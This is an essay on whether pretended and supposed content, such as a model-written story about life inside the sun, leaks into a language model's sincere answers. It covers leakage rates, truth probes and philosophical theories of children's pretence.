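# Keeping pretended and supposed content out of a language model's sincere answers

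## What it means to keep pretended content apart from sincere answers

Pretence is acting or speaking as though something were so without taking it to be so. Liao and Gendler (2011) report in *Pretense and imagination* that make-believe play often appears by the age of 15 months, and that even children that young show few signs of coming to believe that a prop really has the features they pretend it has. Adults do something similar with novels, plays and hypotheses they adopt for the sake of argument. People now frequently ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write stories, play characters and reason from assumptions, often in the same conversation in which they ask for facts. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about how people keep made-up material apart from their beliefs. A newer question is whether made-up material stays out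 of a language model's answers when somebody wants to know how things really are.

Suppose a user asks a model for a science-fiction story about a civilisation that lives inside the sun, unknown to everyone on Earth, and the model writes several pages about cities behind magnetic shields. The user thanks the model and then asks whether anything could really live there. The right answer is no, because the sun's interior is plasma at millions of degrees and no known chemistry of life could survive there. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a similar story in a conversation with Google's Gemma 3 model and then tested the model with factual questions.

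A frame is whatever marks content as not sincerely put forward. Here the request for a story opens the frame and the words "in reality" close it. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler uses "quarantining" to describe how people confine an imagined episode to its own domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) gives the example of children at a make-believe tea party, who do not expect the spilled "tea" to wet the real table. A model quarantines a story if the story does not change its sincere answers. Leakage is a change in sincere answers caused by framed content that gave no evidence for the change.

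### Pretending, supposing and going along

In the story, the claim that beings live in the sun is pretended content, which the user and model use without committing to its truth. If the user had written "suppose something could live in the sun; where would it get its energy?", the same claim would have been a supposition, accepted for the sake of reasoning. Philosophers dispute whether supposing is a kind of imagining. Some hold that imaginings carry richer detail, and Gendler has argued that people resist imagining morally repugnant claims but readily suppose them. The difference in detail could matter for models, because a ten-page story gives a model far more text that agrees with the false claim than a one-line "suppose that" does. We therefore shouldn't assume that pretended and supposed content leak equally into sincere answers.

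A user may also believe the claim and ask what the organisms in the sun eat. There is then no frame, and the claim is user-asserted content, which a user puts forward as true. Such claims often appear as presuppositions, things a speaker takes for granted in saying or asking something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) gives the example of a hotel concierge who expresses regret that the pool will be closed today. The guests learn of the closure, although formally the concierge has only presupposed it. A model that answers "hydrogen" when asked what the organisms eat shows premise adoption, which means answering from a claim because the context supplies it. The answer doesn't show whether the model would endorse the claim if the user asked outright.

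User-asserted content also differs from a story in that the user offers it as information, and it is sometimes good information. If a user mentions that her office has moved to Leeds, she can reasonably expect later answers to take account of the move. So when an answer changes after a user's claim, we have to consider how reliable the user is on that subject. This question doesn't arise with the story about the sun, which wasn't offered as information.

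Philosophers of language usually judge whether an answer is sincere by the speaker's state of mind. J. L. Austin, for example, compared a lie to a promise that the speaker does not intend to keep. This test is hard to apply to language models because people dispute whether they have beliefs or intentions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, gives a more usable test. It defines a sincere assertion as a genuine first-person assertion that a claim is true, and a performative assertion as one that both parties know does not directly express the speaker's own views. Role-play and persuasive essays written at a user's request are performative and do not breach the company's honesty norms. Under the same document, Claude can explain what a tarot card means within the practice of tarot without vouching for tarot, because the user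 can still ask directly whether tarot predicts anything.

The question about life in the sun is a direct question of that sort. A sincere answer is one given outside any frame to a question about how things really are. This definition depends on the occasion, so we can apply it without judging the model's mind. A sincere answer can still be wrong, as when a model repeats the story after the frame has closed.

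### Leakage, learning and import

Fiction can properly change what people think. Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from Fiction* that Victor Hugo meant many passages of *Notre Dame de Paris* to inform readers about the cathedral's history and condition, and that those passages influenced its later restoration. It would be wrong to call what readers learn about Paris this way leakage. Currie and colleagues distinguish learning from being misled by how reliable the fiction is on the point in question. Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* is a fair source for the fact that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason among other charges, because historical novels normally respect the major known events of their period. It is a poor source for Boleyn's character, because the historical record is equivocal and Mantel claimed the right to speculate as a novelist. The same book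 can therefore support learning on one point and mislead on another, even if Mantel's guess about Boleyn's character happens to be right.

The sun story is an unusually clear case by this standard. The model wrote the story itself, so the text contains no new observation of the sun. Writing it may help the model recall facts from training, much as working a problem on paper does, and there would be nothing wrong with a better answer for that reason. But nothing in the story is a reason to think that anything lives on the sun. Studies that use realistic fiction are harder to do, because researchers must first establish which of the fiction's claims a sensible reader would have been right to accept.

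Using real-world knowledge inside a story is not leakage. Readers constantly fill in the blanks of a story with what they believe about the actual world. In *The Trade between Fiction and Reality*, Huemer, Molinari and Petrolini (2022) call this import, and they call the movement of ideas and perspectives from fiction back into life export. The sun story depends on import. Its characters need shields because the real sun is hot, and a model that set aside its knowledge of physics would write a worse story. Good quarantine therefore keeps invented claims inside the story while letting real knowledge in freely. Huemer and colleagues add that much export is "smuggled" past the reader's conscious control, as biases or shifts of perspective. Such effects are hard to catch with yes-or-no questions.

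### Measuring leakage

Models make mistakes without any help from fiction, so a wrong answer after a story proves little by itself. The leakage rate corrects for this. It is the share of sincere answers that follow the framed claim after the frame has closed, minus the share that follow it when there was no frame:

leakage rate = share following the claim after the frame − share following it without any frame

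Suppose an experimenter asks a model the sun question 100 times after the story, and the model answers 14 times that life in the sun is possible. Asked 100 times in fresh conversations with no story, it gives that answer twice. The leakage rate is 14% minus 2%, or 12 percentage points. With samples this small, the usual 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 points. The rate can also be negative if the story makes the model more cautious.

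This subtraction depends on several choices. The experimenter must decide whether "extremely unlikely, but who knows" counts as accepting the claim. Misconceptions that a model already repeats 90% of the time leave room for at most 10 points of leakage, so rates for different claims are not directly comparable. The conversation must also make clear that the fiction has ended. If the user asks only "could anything live there?", the model may reasonably take the question to be about the story and answer yes, and counting that answer as leakage would inflate the rate. A control conversation with an equally long story on another subject would also help separate the effect of this particular claim from the effect of having just written ten pages of fiction.

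### Context and weights

A language model can hold content in its weights or in its context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of this training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of documents, and in doing so learns a lot about the world. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further to make the replies of the "assistant" in a dialogue more helpful and accurate. The context is the text currently in front of the model: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own replies so far.

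The story about the sun is only in the context. It is gone when the user opens a new conversation, unless somebody supplies it again, but what the model learnt about the sun in training remains. People have no such clean division, since reading a novel leaves traces in the same brain that holds the reader's beliefs. A false claim reaches a model's weights only through training. Researchers sometimes train one in deliberately by synthetic document fine-tuning, which means further training on generated documents written as though the claim were true.

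A language model behaves differently when a false fact is in its prompt than when the fact has been trained into its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, false facts in a marked part of its prompt. When the ordinary model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Models with the same fact trained into their weights asserted it as their own knowledge. Keeping track of where a claim came from is a modest form of separation, and the ordinary model did it without special training. But the prompts presented the claims as facts, which makes them closer to user-asserted content than to a story. Training can also weaken this separation. Another version of the model was trained on documents about some ten thousand other false facts, each document preceded by its fact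 in the prompt. On simple questions about facts new to both models, this version acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the ordinary model.

### Activations and truth probes

A model's answers are only part of the evidence. It might answer "no" when asked whether there is life in the sun while something inside it has shifted towards "yes", or play along with a user's claim while internally still treating it as false. To look for such mismatches, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text. The model breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds up a list of numbers for each token in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. The model's weights are the same whatever the text, but its activations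 depend on everything in the context so far, so a story can alter the activations behind a later answer.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to tell true statements from false ones by their activations. They run the model on many statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, where the model has been able to draw on the whole sentence. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 true and 800 false statements. A linear probe then computes

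p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is an equally long list of numbers that the probe learns. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a constant that shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the statement is true. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88 and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. The truth direction is the line that w defines in the space of all possible activations, and moving along it raises or lowers the score.

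Lampinen and colleagues used questions and answers instead of bare statements. For a question about the sun, they would follow it once with "yes" and once with "no", score the activations at each answer, and subtract the wrong answer's score from the right answer's. A positive difference means the signal still matches the truth. Doing this before and after a story shows whether the story changed the signal, even for answers the model would never have given on its own.

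A probe that separates true statements from false ones may not be detecting truth. It learns whatever feature separates its training examples, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that this feature is often only correlated with the intended one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about which country a city is in. On these statements, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth of Llama's 32 layers onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored true negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as false, and false ones as true. One natural explanation is that the early layers register whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth only in sentences without a "not". The problem went away in the middle layers, so a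 probe's verdict can depend on which layer the researcher probes.

Scores can be misread in the same way after a model reads a story. If the score for "beings live inside the sun" rises, the model may have revised its own assessment, meaning what it would treat as true outside the story. But the score may also have risen because the sentence now fits the preceding text better. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood, and this doubt applies to every study of this kind.

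Researchers have interpreted such evidence in three ways. One view, supported by the experiments of Sturgeon and colleagues, is that playing a role changes what a model writes but leaves its own assessment of truth largely unchanged. A rival view, supported mainly by the work of Lampinen and colleagues, is that a conversation can also change what the model represents as true. The most radical view starts from the proposal of Marks and colleagues that the assistant is itself a character the model simulates, and concludes that a model has no assessment of truth outside the roles it plays.

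## The view that pretence has its own workspace in the mind

One of the most influential accounts of how people keep pretence apart from belief holds that pretence has its own compartment in the mind. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich set it out in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000) and developed it in their 2003 book *Mindreading*. Sinhababu's *Imagination and Belief* quotes a description of views of this kind as the orthodoxy among philosophers of imagination.

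### What a theory of pretence has to explain

Nichols and Stich worried that philosophers who invent their own examples of pretence will miss things, so they gathered real ones. They took some from published records of children playing, and they asked ten college students to act out scenes such as dining in a fancy restaurant, talking on a banana as if it were a phone, and being a dead cat.

An episode of pretence usually begins with a premise, such as "we are having a tea party". Other players can reject it, as a four-year-old called Abe did when his friend proposed a monster, because it was "too scary". The players then work out what follows from the premise. A student playing a cashier charged $4.85 for a meal, took $20 in play money and handed back $15.15. Players also add details that don't follow from anything. One diner made up an allergy to pepper, and one waiter brought out a Japanese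 sword to cut lamb chops, then beheaded a guest with it. Pretenders also act, for example by holding bananas to their ears or lying stiffly on the floor. A theory should explain both how they know what to do and why they do anything at all.

The last feature is the limited effect of pretence on later belief, which Nichols and Stich call cognitive quarantine. They asked the students whether they had ever got confused and thought they were really in a restaurant, and all of them said no. This is weak evidence, since few adults would say yes to that question on video, but the phenomenon is familiar enough. Nichols and Stich also cite a 1991 experiment in which Gopnik and Slaughter found that three- and four-year-olds easily recalled what they had pretended earlier, although most of the three-year-olds could not report their own earlier false beliefs. So after the game ends, the child still remembers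 pretending that the banana was a telephone, but doesn't come to believe that it was one.

### The parts of the theory

Nichols and Stich start from a common picture of the mind as containing beliefs and desires. Perception and inference produce beliefs, bodily needs produce some desires, and practical reasoning combines the two to choose an action. In their diagrams, a person who believes that Socrates was an Athenian has a representation with that content in a "Belief Box", and a person who wants sunshine tomorrow has one in a "Desire Box". Each box stands for a group of mental states with similar causes and effects, not a place in the brain.

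Nichols and Stich add to this picture the Possible World Box, a workspace where the mind builds and temporarily stores a description of how things would be if some assumption were true. The person need not believe the assumption or want it to be true, and it can even be impossible, such as "there is a greatest prime number". They suspect that the box evolved for planning, hypothetical reasoning or understanding other people, and that pretence makes use of it. Later writers often call it the Pretense Box or the Imagination Box.

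Little can be inferred from a premise in the workspace without background knowledge. From "this is a telephone" alone, nobody could work out that one end goes to the ear. So, as a first approximation, the mind puts everything in the Belief Box into the workspace along with the premise. The inference mechanism that ordinarily works on beliefs then works on this mixture. It can do this because representations in the workspace and the Belief Box are in the same "code". "The cup is full" has the same form and meaning in both, so any mechanism that can process one can process the other.

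Copying every belief into the workspace would create a contradiction, because the child believes the cup is empty and is pretending it is full. Nichols and Stich point out that people constantly deal with similar clashes. For example, Nichols believes his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her, and then he hears the bear hit the floor and the baby giggle. He gives up a few beliefs about the baby and keeps nearly all his others. Nichols and Stich call whatever mechanism does this the UpDater. When a pretence begins, the UpDater treats the premise like a newly learned fact and removes or alters whatever conflicts with it. It makes these changes only in the workspace, so the child still believes the cup is empty.

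Beliefs also include scripts, which are packets of knowledge about how situations usually go. Everyone who acted out the fast-food scene ordered first, then paid, then ate. But a script doesn't settle whether the customer wants ketchup, and people can depart from it, as the waiter with the sword did. Another component, the Script Elaborator, fills in what the premise, the imported beliefs and the earlier events of the game leave open. Nichols and Stich admit that they can't say in detail how it works. Langland-Hassan objects in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief* (2012) that positing it does little more than mark where an explanation is needed. Sinhababu suggests that the pretender's desires about how the game should go probably explain much of how these details get filled in.

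### The tea party, step by step

*Pretending and believing* (Leslie, 1994) describes the best-known test case. The psychologist Alan Leslie played at a toy seal's birthday party with ten children aged between 26 and 36 months. Each child pretended to fill two toy cups from a bottle. Leslie then turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back beside the other and asked the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Although both cups had been empty throughout, all ten children identified the one he had turned over as the empty one. If they had been guessing, the chance of all ten choosing correctly would have been (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000.

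The children also followed other games of this sort. When the seal upturned a "full" cup over a toy pig's head, some said that the pig had got wet and one wiped him with a tissue. When a toy lamb rolled about on a patch of table that Leslie had said was a muddy puddle, they dried it or remarked on the mud. The only failures came from two children who said they didn't know or gave no answer.

Nichols and Stich call the upturned cup the green one. On their theory, the two boxes would hold roughly the following at each point in the game with the cups.

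| Moment in the game | Belief Box | Possible World Box |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | Both cups are empty. Liquid falls out of upturned cups. | (nothing yet) |
| The child accepts the premise | No change | We are having a tea party. Liquid falls out of upturned cups. |
| The cups are "filled" | Both cups are still empty. | Both cups are full. |
| Leslie upturns the green cup | Both cups are still empty. | The green cup is empty. The other cup is full. |

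At the end of the game, "the green cup is empty" is in both boxes, so the child is pretending something that she also knows to be true. In the workspace, she reached it by reasoning about imaginary tea. She didn't reach it there by looking into the cup, because the other cup looks just as empty and she calls that one full. So a pretence can be true, and its content can't distinguish it from a belief. Nichols and Stich make the same point with two people. Bill may believe that the earth is flat while Sue only pretends that it is, and both represent the same situation.

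On this view, the two states differ in functional role, meaning what causes them and what they cause. If the child believed that the second cup was full, she might drink from it when thirsty, and looking inside would correct her. The same representation in the Possible World Box comes from the game, persists when she looks inside the cup and doesn't lead her to expect a drink.

Leslie's test questions were all about the game. The children's answers show that two-year-olds can reason accurately within a pretence that contradicts what they can see, but don't directly measure what the children believed about the cups after the party.

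### How a pretence produces action

If the contents of the workspace don't act as beliefs, it is not obvious why the child points at anything. Nichols and Stich answer that the workspace affects behaviour indirectly. As the description in it grows, the pretender forms real beliefs of the form

if p were the case, then q₁ and q₂ and … and qₙ would (or might) be the case

where p is the premise and the q's are what the workspace has come to contain. The child at the tea party believes that if there had been tea in both cups, the green one would now be empty and the other full. This belief belongs in the Belief Box with all the others, and it is consistent with the belief that neither cup has anything in it. The child also has a real desire to behave much as someone would in the imagined situation. Ordinary practical reasoning combines this belief and this desire, and she points to the green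 cup.

This explains why pretenders usually stop before completing the real action. A student who was pretending to hear a burglar touched 9-1-1 on a real telephone without pressing the buttons, because she wanted to act something like a frightened householder but didn't want the police to come. Nichols and Stich use such cases to argue that pretenders don't have imaginary desires as well as imaginary beliefs. If children had an imaginary desire for pie and an imaginary belief that the mud is a pie, we would expect them to eat the mud. A person pretending to be a dead cat also can't be acting on the cat's desires, because dead cats have none.

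Critics argued that people who are pretending don't always behave as they would if the premise were true. Devitt (2006), in *Some Problems with a Behavioristic account of Early Group Pretense*, pointed out that a child would listen to a teddy bear that could really talk, whereas a child who pretends that her teddy can talk does the voice herself. Friedman and Leslie (2007) gave the example of a girl who pushes a pencil along a table saying "vroom", which is not how anyone behaves around a real car. They also attacked Nichols and Stich's explanation of how a child recognises pretence in somebody else. On that explanation, the child sees her mother behaving in a way that would be appropriate if the premise were true. But a mother who bites into a wax apple by mistake also behaves that way without pretending.

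Stich came to accept these criticisms, and in *The pretense debate*, Stich and Tarzia (2015) call the original account of recognition fatally flawed and propose that pretence is a kind of game. They compare it to watching a video clip and re-creating it with whatever is in the room. The pretender tries to produce events that noticeably resemble those described in the Possible World Box, for example by using a pencil and sound effects to imitate a noisy car going by. An observer learns that a game is on from winks, exaggerated movements and odd tones of voice. She then tries out premises in her own workspace until one fits what she sees. The mother with the wax apple gives no such signals. This revision changes the account of what the pretender is trying to do and how others recognise it, but keeps the workspace.

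### Whether a separate box explains quarantine

Nichols and Stich explain quarantine by saying that people who pretend there is a burglar in the basement don't end up believing it, because they never put that content in their Belief Box. But a box is only a way of grouping states by their causes and effects, so this explanation is close to the claim that pretended content lacks the effects of belief because it is in a state that lacks those effects.

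Nichols and Stich's argument against a rival theory has the same weakness. They read Robert Gordon and John Barker as holding that a pretender simply adds the premise to her existing beliefs. She should then believe in the burglar, and keep believing in him after the game, unless something removes the premise. Gordon and Barker could reply that the premise carries a special mark that stops the mind from treating it as a belief. Nichols and Stich answer that a mark that does this is just a separate box under another name, and they say the same of the marked or "decoupled" copies in Leslie's own theory. They may well be right, but if a box and a mark are the same thing, using either word doesn't explain what keeps the pretence from becoming a belief.

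The theory makes more substantive claims alongside the box, any of which could turn out to be false: pretence and belief share an inference mechanism and a code, pretended content reaches the Belief Box only as part of a conditional, and one workspace serves both pretence and hypothetical reasoning. Nichols and Stich propose checking whether people who have difficulty pretending also have difficulty reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. Devitt thinks that the evidence from autism already counts against them. Autistic children tend to do little pretend play, yet they do well on a task about photographs that requires them to hold contradictory contents in mind. I don't find this decisive, because the task may not need the workspace. A child can have an ordinary belief about what an out-of-date photograph shows without supposing that things are still that way.

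Langland-Hassan argues that a separate workspace is "either needless or useless", and that pretence requires only ordinary beliefs and desires. To conclude that the green cup would be empty, the child must already believe that liquid falls out of upturned cups. If she does, she can infer "if the cup had been full, it would now be empty" without first representing the cup as full. If she doesn't, putting "the cup is full" into a workspace will not help her.

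This is a strong objection to using the tea party as evidence for the box, because Nichols and Stich already need the child to have those "if" beliefs to explain her pointing. Sinhababu replies that Langland-Hassan's approach suits pretend behaviour better than daydreaming or reading a novel, where people represent a great deal while doing very little. The reply seems fair, but it makes the case for a separate workspace depend on other kinds of imagining rather than on children's games. Langland-Hassan allows that minds may contain redundant parts, and that the way abilities break down separately in different people might still show that the box exists.

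### Getting the right beliefs into the workspace

The UpDater has to work out which beliefs to change when one new fact comes in, which is hard. This is a form of what cognitive scientists call the frame problem, and Nichols and Stich admit they have no idea how people solve it. They argue that people obviously do solve it whenever they learn something surprising, so pretence needs no extra mechanism. This seems right as far as it goes, because every account of belief already has the same unsolved problem.

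Pretence adds some puzzles of its own. When someone pretends that a banana is a telephone, something has to settle whether the telephone has a peel. Nichols and Stich asked students who were talking into bananas as pretend telephones whether they were also pretending that one can sometimes peel or eat a telephone, and the students said they weren't. Nichols and Stich suggest that the premise is "this is a telephone", where "this" merely picks out the object in the hand, rather than "this banana is a telephone", so the pretend telephone doesn't take on the properties of bananas.

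Relevance is a separate difficulty. A child's belief that her grandmother lives by the sea is consistent with a tea party, so on the simplest version of the theory it goes into the workspace. Langland-Hassan points out that a workspace containing nearly all of the child's beliefs can't explain why she thinks about the tea and not about her grandmother. In a note, Nichols and Stich offer another version, in which the UpDater lets in only beliefs that are both consistent with the premise and relevant to it. That would keep the grandmother out, but they don't say how the UpDater would determine which beliefs are relevant. Langland-Hassan grants that this problem extends beyond pretence. Somebody wondering which old classmate is now a lawyer also has to bring the right memories to mind. The theory leaves the problem unsolved, but that doesn't refute it.

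The child's workspace also has to take in new material after the game has started, as when Leslie pours or the seal tips a cup. Weinberg and Meskin (2006), in *Puzzling over the Imagination*, extended the architecture and applied it to problems about fiction, including why people resist imagining some things. Stich and Tarzia adopt their distinction between "punctate" input, which arrives at a single point, and "streaming" input, which continues as the scene unfolds. Streaming input updates an observer's workspace with whatever another player introduces.

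### What the theory would let through

A pretence workspace would be useless if nothing could leave it, and in Nichols and Stich's account content can leave in several ways. People remember what they pretended, and these memories are accurate beliefs about a game. People also form conditional beliefs, some of them useful. Nichols and Stich mention using the same mechanisms to work out what heavy rain would do to one's house. Someone who does this and then clears the gutters is not showing leakage, because they learned something by thinking it through.

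The "if" beliefs can be wrong, because the workspace contains invented details as well as sound inferences, and the formula for "if" beliefs covers both. Someone who imagines the flood and adds a burst pipe for effect could come to believe that heavy rain bursts pipes. The words "or might" in the formula lessen this problem, but the theory has no component that separates the invented details from the inferences.

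Pretended content can also affect people through their emotions. If the emotional systems read the same code as the inference mechanism, imagined danger should frighten people somewhat as real danger does, as Abe evidently expected. Nichols and Stich cite a study by David Buss and colleagues in which men's heart rates rose significantly when they imagined their partners having sex with someone else. Gendler uses the term "imaginative contagion" for cases in which merely imagining something has effects like those of believing it. But a shared code may predict more distress than people feel, since audiences laugh at the end of the world in *Dr. Strangelove*. According to Sinhababu, Nichols later replied that people's desires direct their attention. Someone who wants to enjoy a black comedy doesn't dwell on the billions of dead, and would be horrified if she did.

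The theory also allows the UpDater to behave differently in the two boxes. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment by Ziva Kunda in which heavy caffeine users were much less willing than light users to believe evidence that caffeine was harmful. They suggest that wanting a claim to be false may matter less in the workspace. If so, a heavy coffee drinker might reason well from "suppose caffeine is harmful" while still resisting the claim itself.

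The theory gives no reason to expect that a person will come to believe the pretended content itself. Nichols and Stich write that there is "no danger" of a child concluding that some bananas really are telephones. A few such mistakes wouldn't refute them, since they describe what typically happens and any mechanism can fail. A mistake could arise through memory, for example, if a person who once remembered "I pretended that p" later remembered only "p". But the theory has no component that records where a remembered claim came from, so it can't predict when such mistakes should be rare or common.

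## The views that pretence uses marked copies, or only ordinary beliefs

Nichols and Stich took much of their thinking about quarantine from Alan Leslie, the psychologist who ran the tea-party experiment. In 1987 Leslie proposed that the mind marks pretended content, as a writer puts quotation marks round somebody else's words. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan thinks pretenders need neither a mark nor a separate workspace, because ordinary beliefs that never conflict with reality are enough.

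### Leslie's marked copies

In Leslie's best-known example, a mother holds a banana to her face, pretends to talk to Daddy, and hands the banana to her child, who says hello. A two-year-old is still learning what bananas and telephones are, so if she stored "this banana is a telephone" with the rest of her knowledge, she might conclude that bananas can make calls. Leslie called this danger "representational abuse".

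Leslie called representations that track the real world, such as "this is a banana", "primary representations". When a pretend game begins, a mechanism called the decoupler copies a primary representation and suspends the copy's usual links to the world. Leslie wrote these copies in quotation marks. A newspaper reader can understand that a minister said "the roads are dry" while looking at a photograph of a flood, and in Leslie's theory the quotation marks let the child do something similar.

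Leslie distinguished three forms of pretence by what each suspends. Treating a banana as a telephone suspends reference, because "telephone" refers to a banana. Pretending that a doll's clean face is dirty suspends truth. Pretending that an empty cup has tea in it suspends existence, because there is no tea for the thought to be about.

Reports of belief have the same peculiarities. Tom may believe that Mark Twain piloted steamboats without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although they are the same man. He may also believe that a clean face is dirty, or that a ghost lives upstairs when there are no ghosts. Leslie took the parallel as a sign that pretending and understanding other minds depend on the same mental mechanisms.

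The theory joins the marked copy to a person and an object through a relation:

PRETEND(agent, object, "decoupled content")

When the mother talks into the banana, the child represents PRETEND(mother, this banana, "it is a telephone"). She stores this whole structure as a belief, which is true because her mother is pretending. The child can pretend alone by putting herself in her mother's place in the formula, or join in by putting "we" there. She can also reason inside the quotation marks. If she represents "the cup is full" and someone tips the cup, she infers "the cup is empty", still in quotation marks.

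Decoupling a representation, as if putting it in quotation marks, isn't enough to make it a pretence. In *Pretense and Representation Revisited*, Leslie (2002) argues that people also need decoupling to think about somebody's false belief, and probably to reason about hypothetical cases. On his account, pretence also requires the concept PRETEND, so nobody can pretend without some idea of pretending, though a baby or a monkey can have beliefs without any idea of what a belief is. His main evidence is that children start to recognise pretence in others at about the same age as they start to pretend, around their second birthday, whereas they have beliefs long before they can attribute beliefs to anyone.

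Leslie adds that pretending is deliberate. A person who ties her laces on purpose has to represent the goal of tying them, so a child who pretends on purpose has to represent the goal of pretending. This argument shows that a pretender must have some idea of what she is doing, but not that she must think of it as a state of mind, which is the point his critics disputed.

### Whether young children understand pretence as a mental state

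On Nichols and Stich's original account, a young child understands her mother's pretence purely as behaviour that would be appropriate if the premise were true. Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, argued that this would allow a confusion even if the separate workspace worked as intended. A child who watches her mother draw with charcoal learns, correctly, that charcoal can serve as a crayon. If all she notices about the banana is that her mother treats it as a telephone, she should likewise learn that bananas are for talking into. She would then have picked up a false belief from the game, even though she never thought the banana was a telephone.

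The mother with the charcoal, like the mother who bites the wax apple, fits the behavioural description without pretending anything. Friedman and Leslie argue that it doesn't help to say children also look for winks, smiles and exaggerated movements, because these cues make the behaviour fit the description less well. For example, a mother who pretends to draw with a stone may make huge strokes that never touch the paper, which is not how people use crayons.

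Langland-Hassan answered that the resemblance only has to be partial. On his account, to pretend that x is a y is to make x like a y in some noticeable ways. A child learns that when she sees such a resemblance together with winks and odd voices, a game has started and she can join in. She therefore has a concept of pretending, which is the concept of a kind of game. Stich and Tarzia credit him with this idea, and their own game account builds on it.

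This seems to meet the objection about charcoal. It also explains why the child doesn't start using bananas as telephones, since what she has learnt is how to play.

Stich and Tarzia add their own objection, that having the concept PRETEND doesn't explain how a child knows which pretence is under way. A mother with a banana might say hello to Daddy, point it at her daughter and say "bang", hide it under her sweater and say "all gone", or push it along the table like a car. PRETEND applies equally to all four, so the child can't work out from the concept alone what to do when her mother hands her the banana. Stich and Tarzia call it "concept magic" to explain such abilities just by saying that the child has a concept. In their theory, the description in the workspace supplies the missing details.

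They also doubt that pretending is a mental state. Leslie had relied on the parallel between reports of pretending and reports of belief, but people also *say* and *write* that a cup is full, and saying and writing are not mental states. Pretending also requires behaviour, as Friedman himself later pointed out. Someone quietly reading a book can believe or imagine that a cup contains juice, but it would be odd to say that she was pretending it did.

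The criticism is fair, but it only concerns what Leslie's theory leaves out. His supporters could borrow the workspace to supply what is missing, and Stich and Tarzia accept that they might.

### What the experiments show

Both sides claim support from experiments with children, many of which Sobel (2023) reviews in *Understanding pretense as causal inference*. In one, 15-month-olds watched an actor pretend to pour water into one of two cups. They looked longer when the actor then "drank" from the other cup, as if they hadn't expected it. In other work, toddlers followed a pretence in which shoes stood in for the cups. These results fit Leslie's theory, but a later study found that 15-month-olds also distinguished expected from unexpected versions of the equivalent real actions. The infants may just notice when one action doesn't follow from another, which they could do without any idea of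 pretending.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the psychologist Angeline Lillard. She told four-year-olds about Moe, a troll who hops like a kangaroo but comes from a land without kangaroos and has never heard of them. An adult would say that Moe can't be pretending to be a kangaroo. Most of the children said he was, although they passed standard tests of understanding false beliefs. In similar studies, four-year-olds said about 65% of the time that a character who had accidentally got muddy stripes on his clothes was pretending to be a tiger. Children have also said that a spinning top was pretending to be a ballerina.

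*Pretend Play as Twin Earth* (Lillard, 2001) describes Leslie's kind of theory as one on which children knowingly handle mental representations when they pretend. Leslie's defence is that a child can have a concept while knowing very little about it, just as a child can recognise cows without knowing that they are vertebrates. He doubts that two-year-olds know that pretending is a mental state, but thinks they can still have the concept PRETEND. The defence is reasonable, but if a child can have the concept while making Moe-style mistakes at four, it is hard to say which mistakes would show that a two-year-old lacked it.

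The Moe test may also be harder than it looks. Sobel suspected that children understand that wanting to pretend leads to certain actions, but not that a pretender must first know about the thing being imitated. Four-year-olds know that toys need batteries, so he put pictures of animals on batteries and fitted the one showing an animal Moe knew about into Moe's backpack. About 70% of the children's answers were correct, compared with 35% when the pictures were on wooden rods of the same size. This large effect of changing the props suggests that the original failures are weak evidence about whether children think of pretence as mental.

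There is some direct evidence that children see more than movements. Rakoczy, Tomasello and Striano (2004) had children aged two to three watch adults who were either pretending to do something or trying to do it. The children pretended in response to the pretenders and used the tools properly in response to the others. They evidently recognised two different purposes, but they could do that just by recognising that somebody is playing, so the result doesn't show whether they understand pretence as a mental state or as a game.

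The evidence for Leslie's argument from timing is also mixed. Friedman and Leslie cite observational studies that report no early period of purely solitary pretence, but Sobel cites others in which children typically pretended alone before they pretended with other people. The evidence as a whole seems to fit the view that young children treat pretence as a game at least as well as the view that they have an early concept of a mental state. None of these experiments tested what the children believed once the pretence was over.

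### Pretending with ordinary beliefs

Langland-Hassan's theory is called the single-attitude theory because it explains pretence without any attitude of imagining over and above belief, although it also needs desires. To imagine that something is so, Langland-Hassan proposes, is to judge what would probably happen if it were so, using generalisations that one already believes. To pretend is to act on such judgements, out of a desire to make one thing resemble another. He works through the tea party belief by belief, and the child with the banana could reason in the same way:

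1. Mum is talking into this banana in a funny voice and smiling.
2. She is starting a game in which we act in ways that would fit if this were a telephone.
3. If this were a telephone and Daddy were on the line, it would make sense to say hello to him.
4. So, in this game, I should say hello.

A child pretending that a banana is a telephone believes "this is a banana" and "if this were a telephone, it would make sense to say hello". She wants to play, so she says hello. Both beliefs are ordinary, and both can be true. She doesn't believe "this is a telephone", so there is nothing to quarantine. Her second belief contains that false claim, but she can hold the belief without believing the claim, just as someone can believe that the earth is not flat without believing that it is flat.

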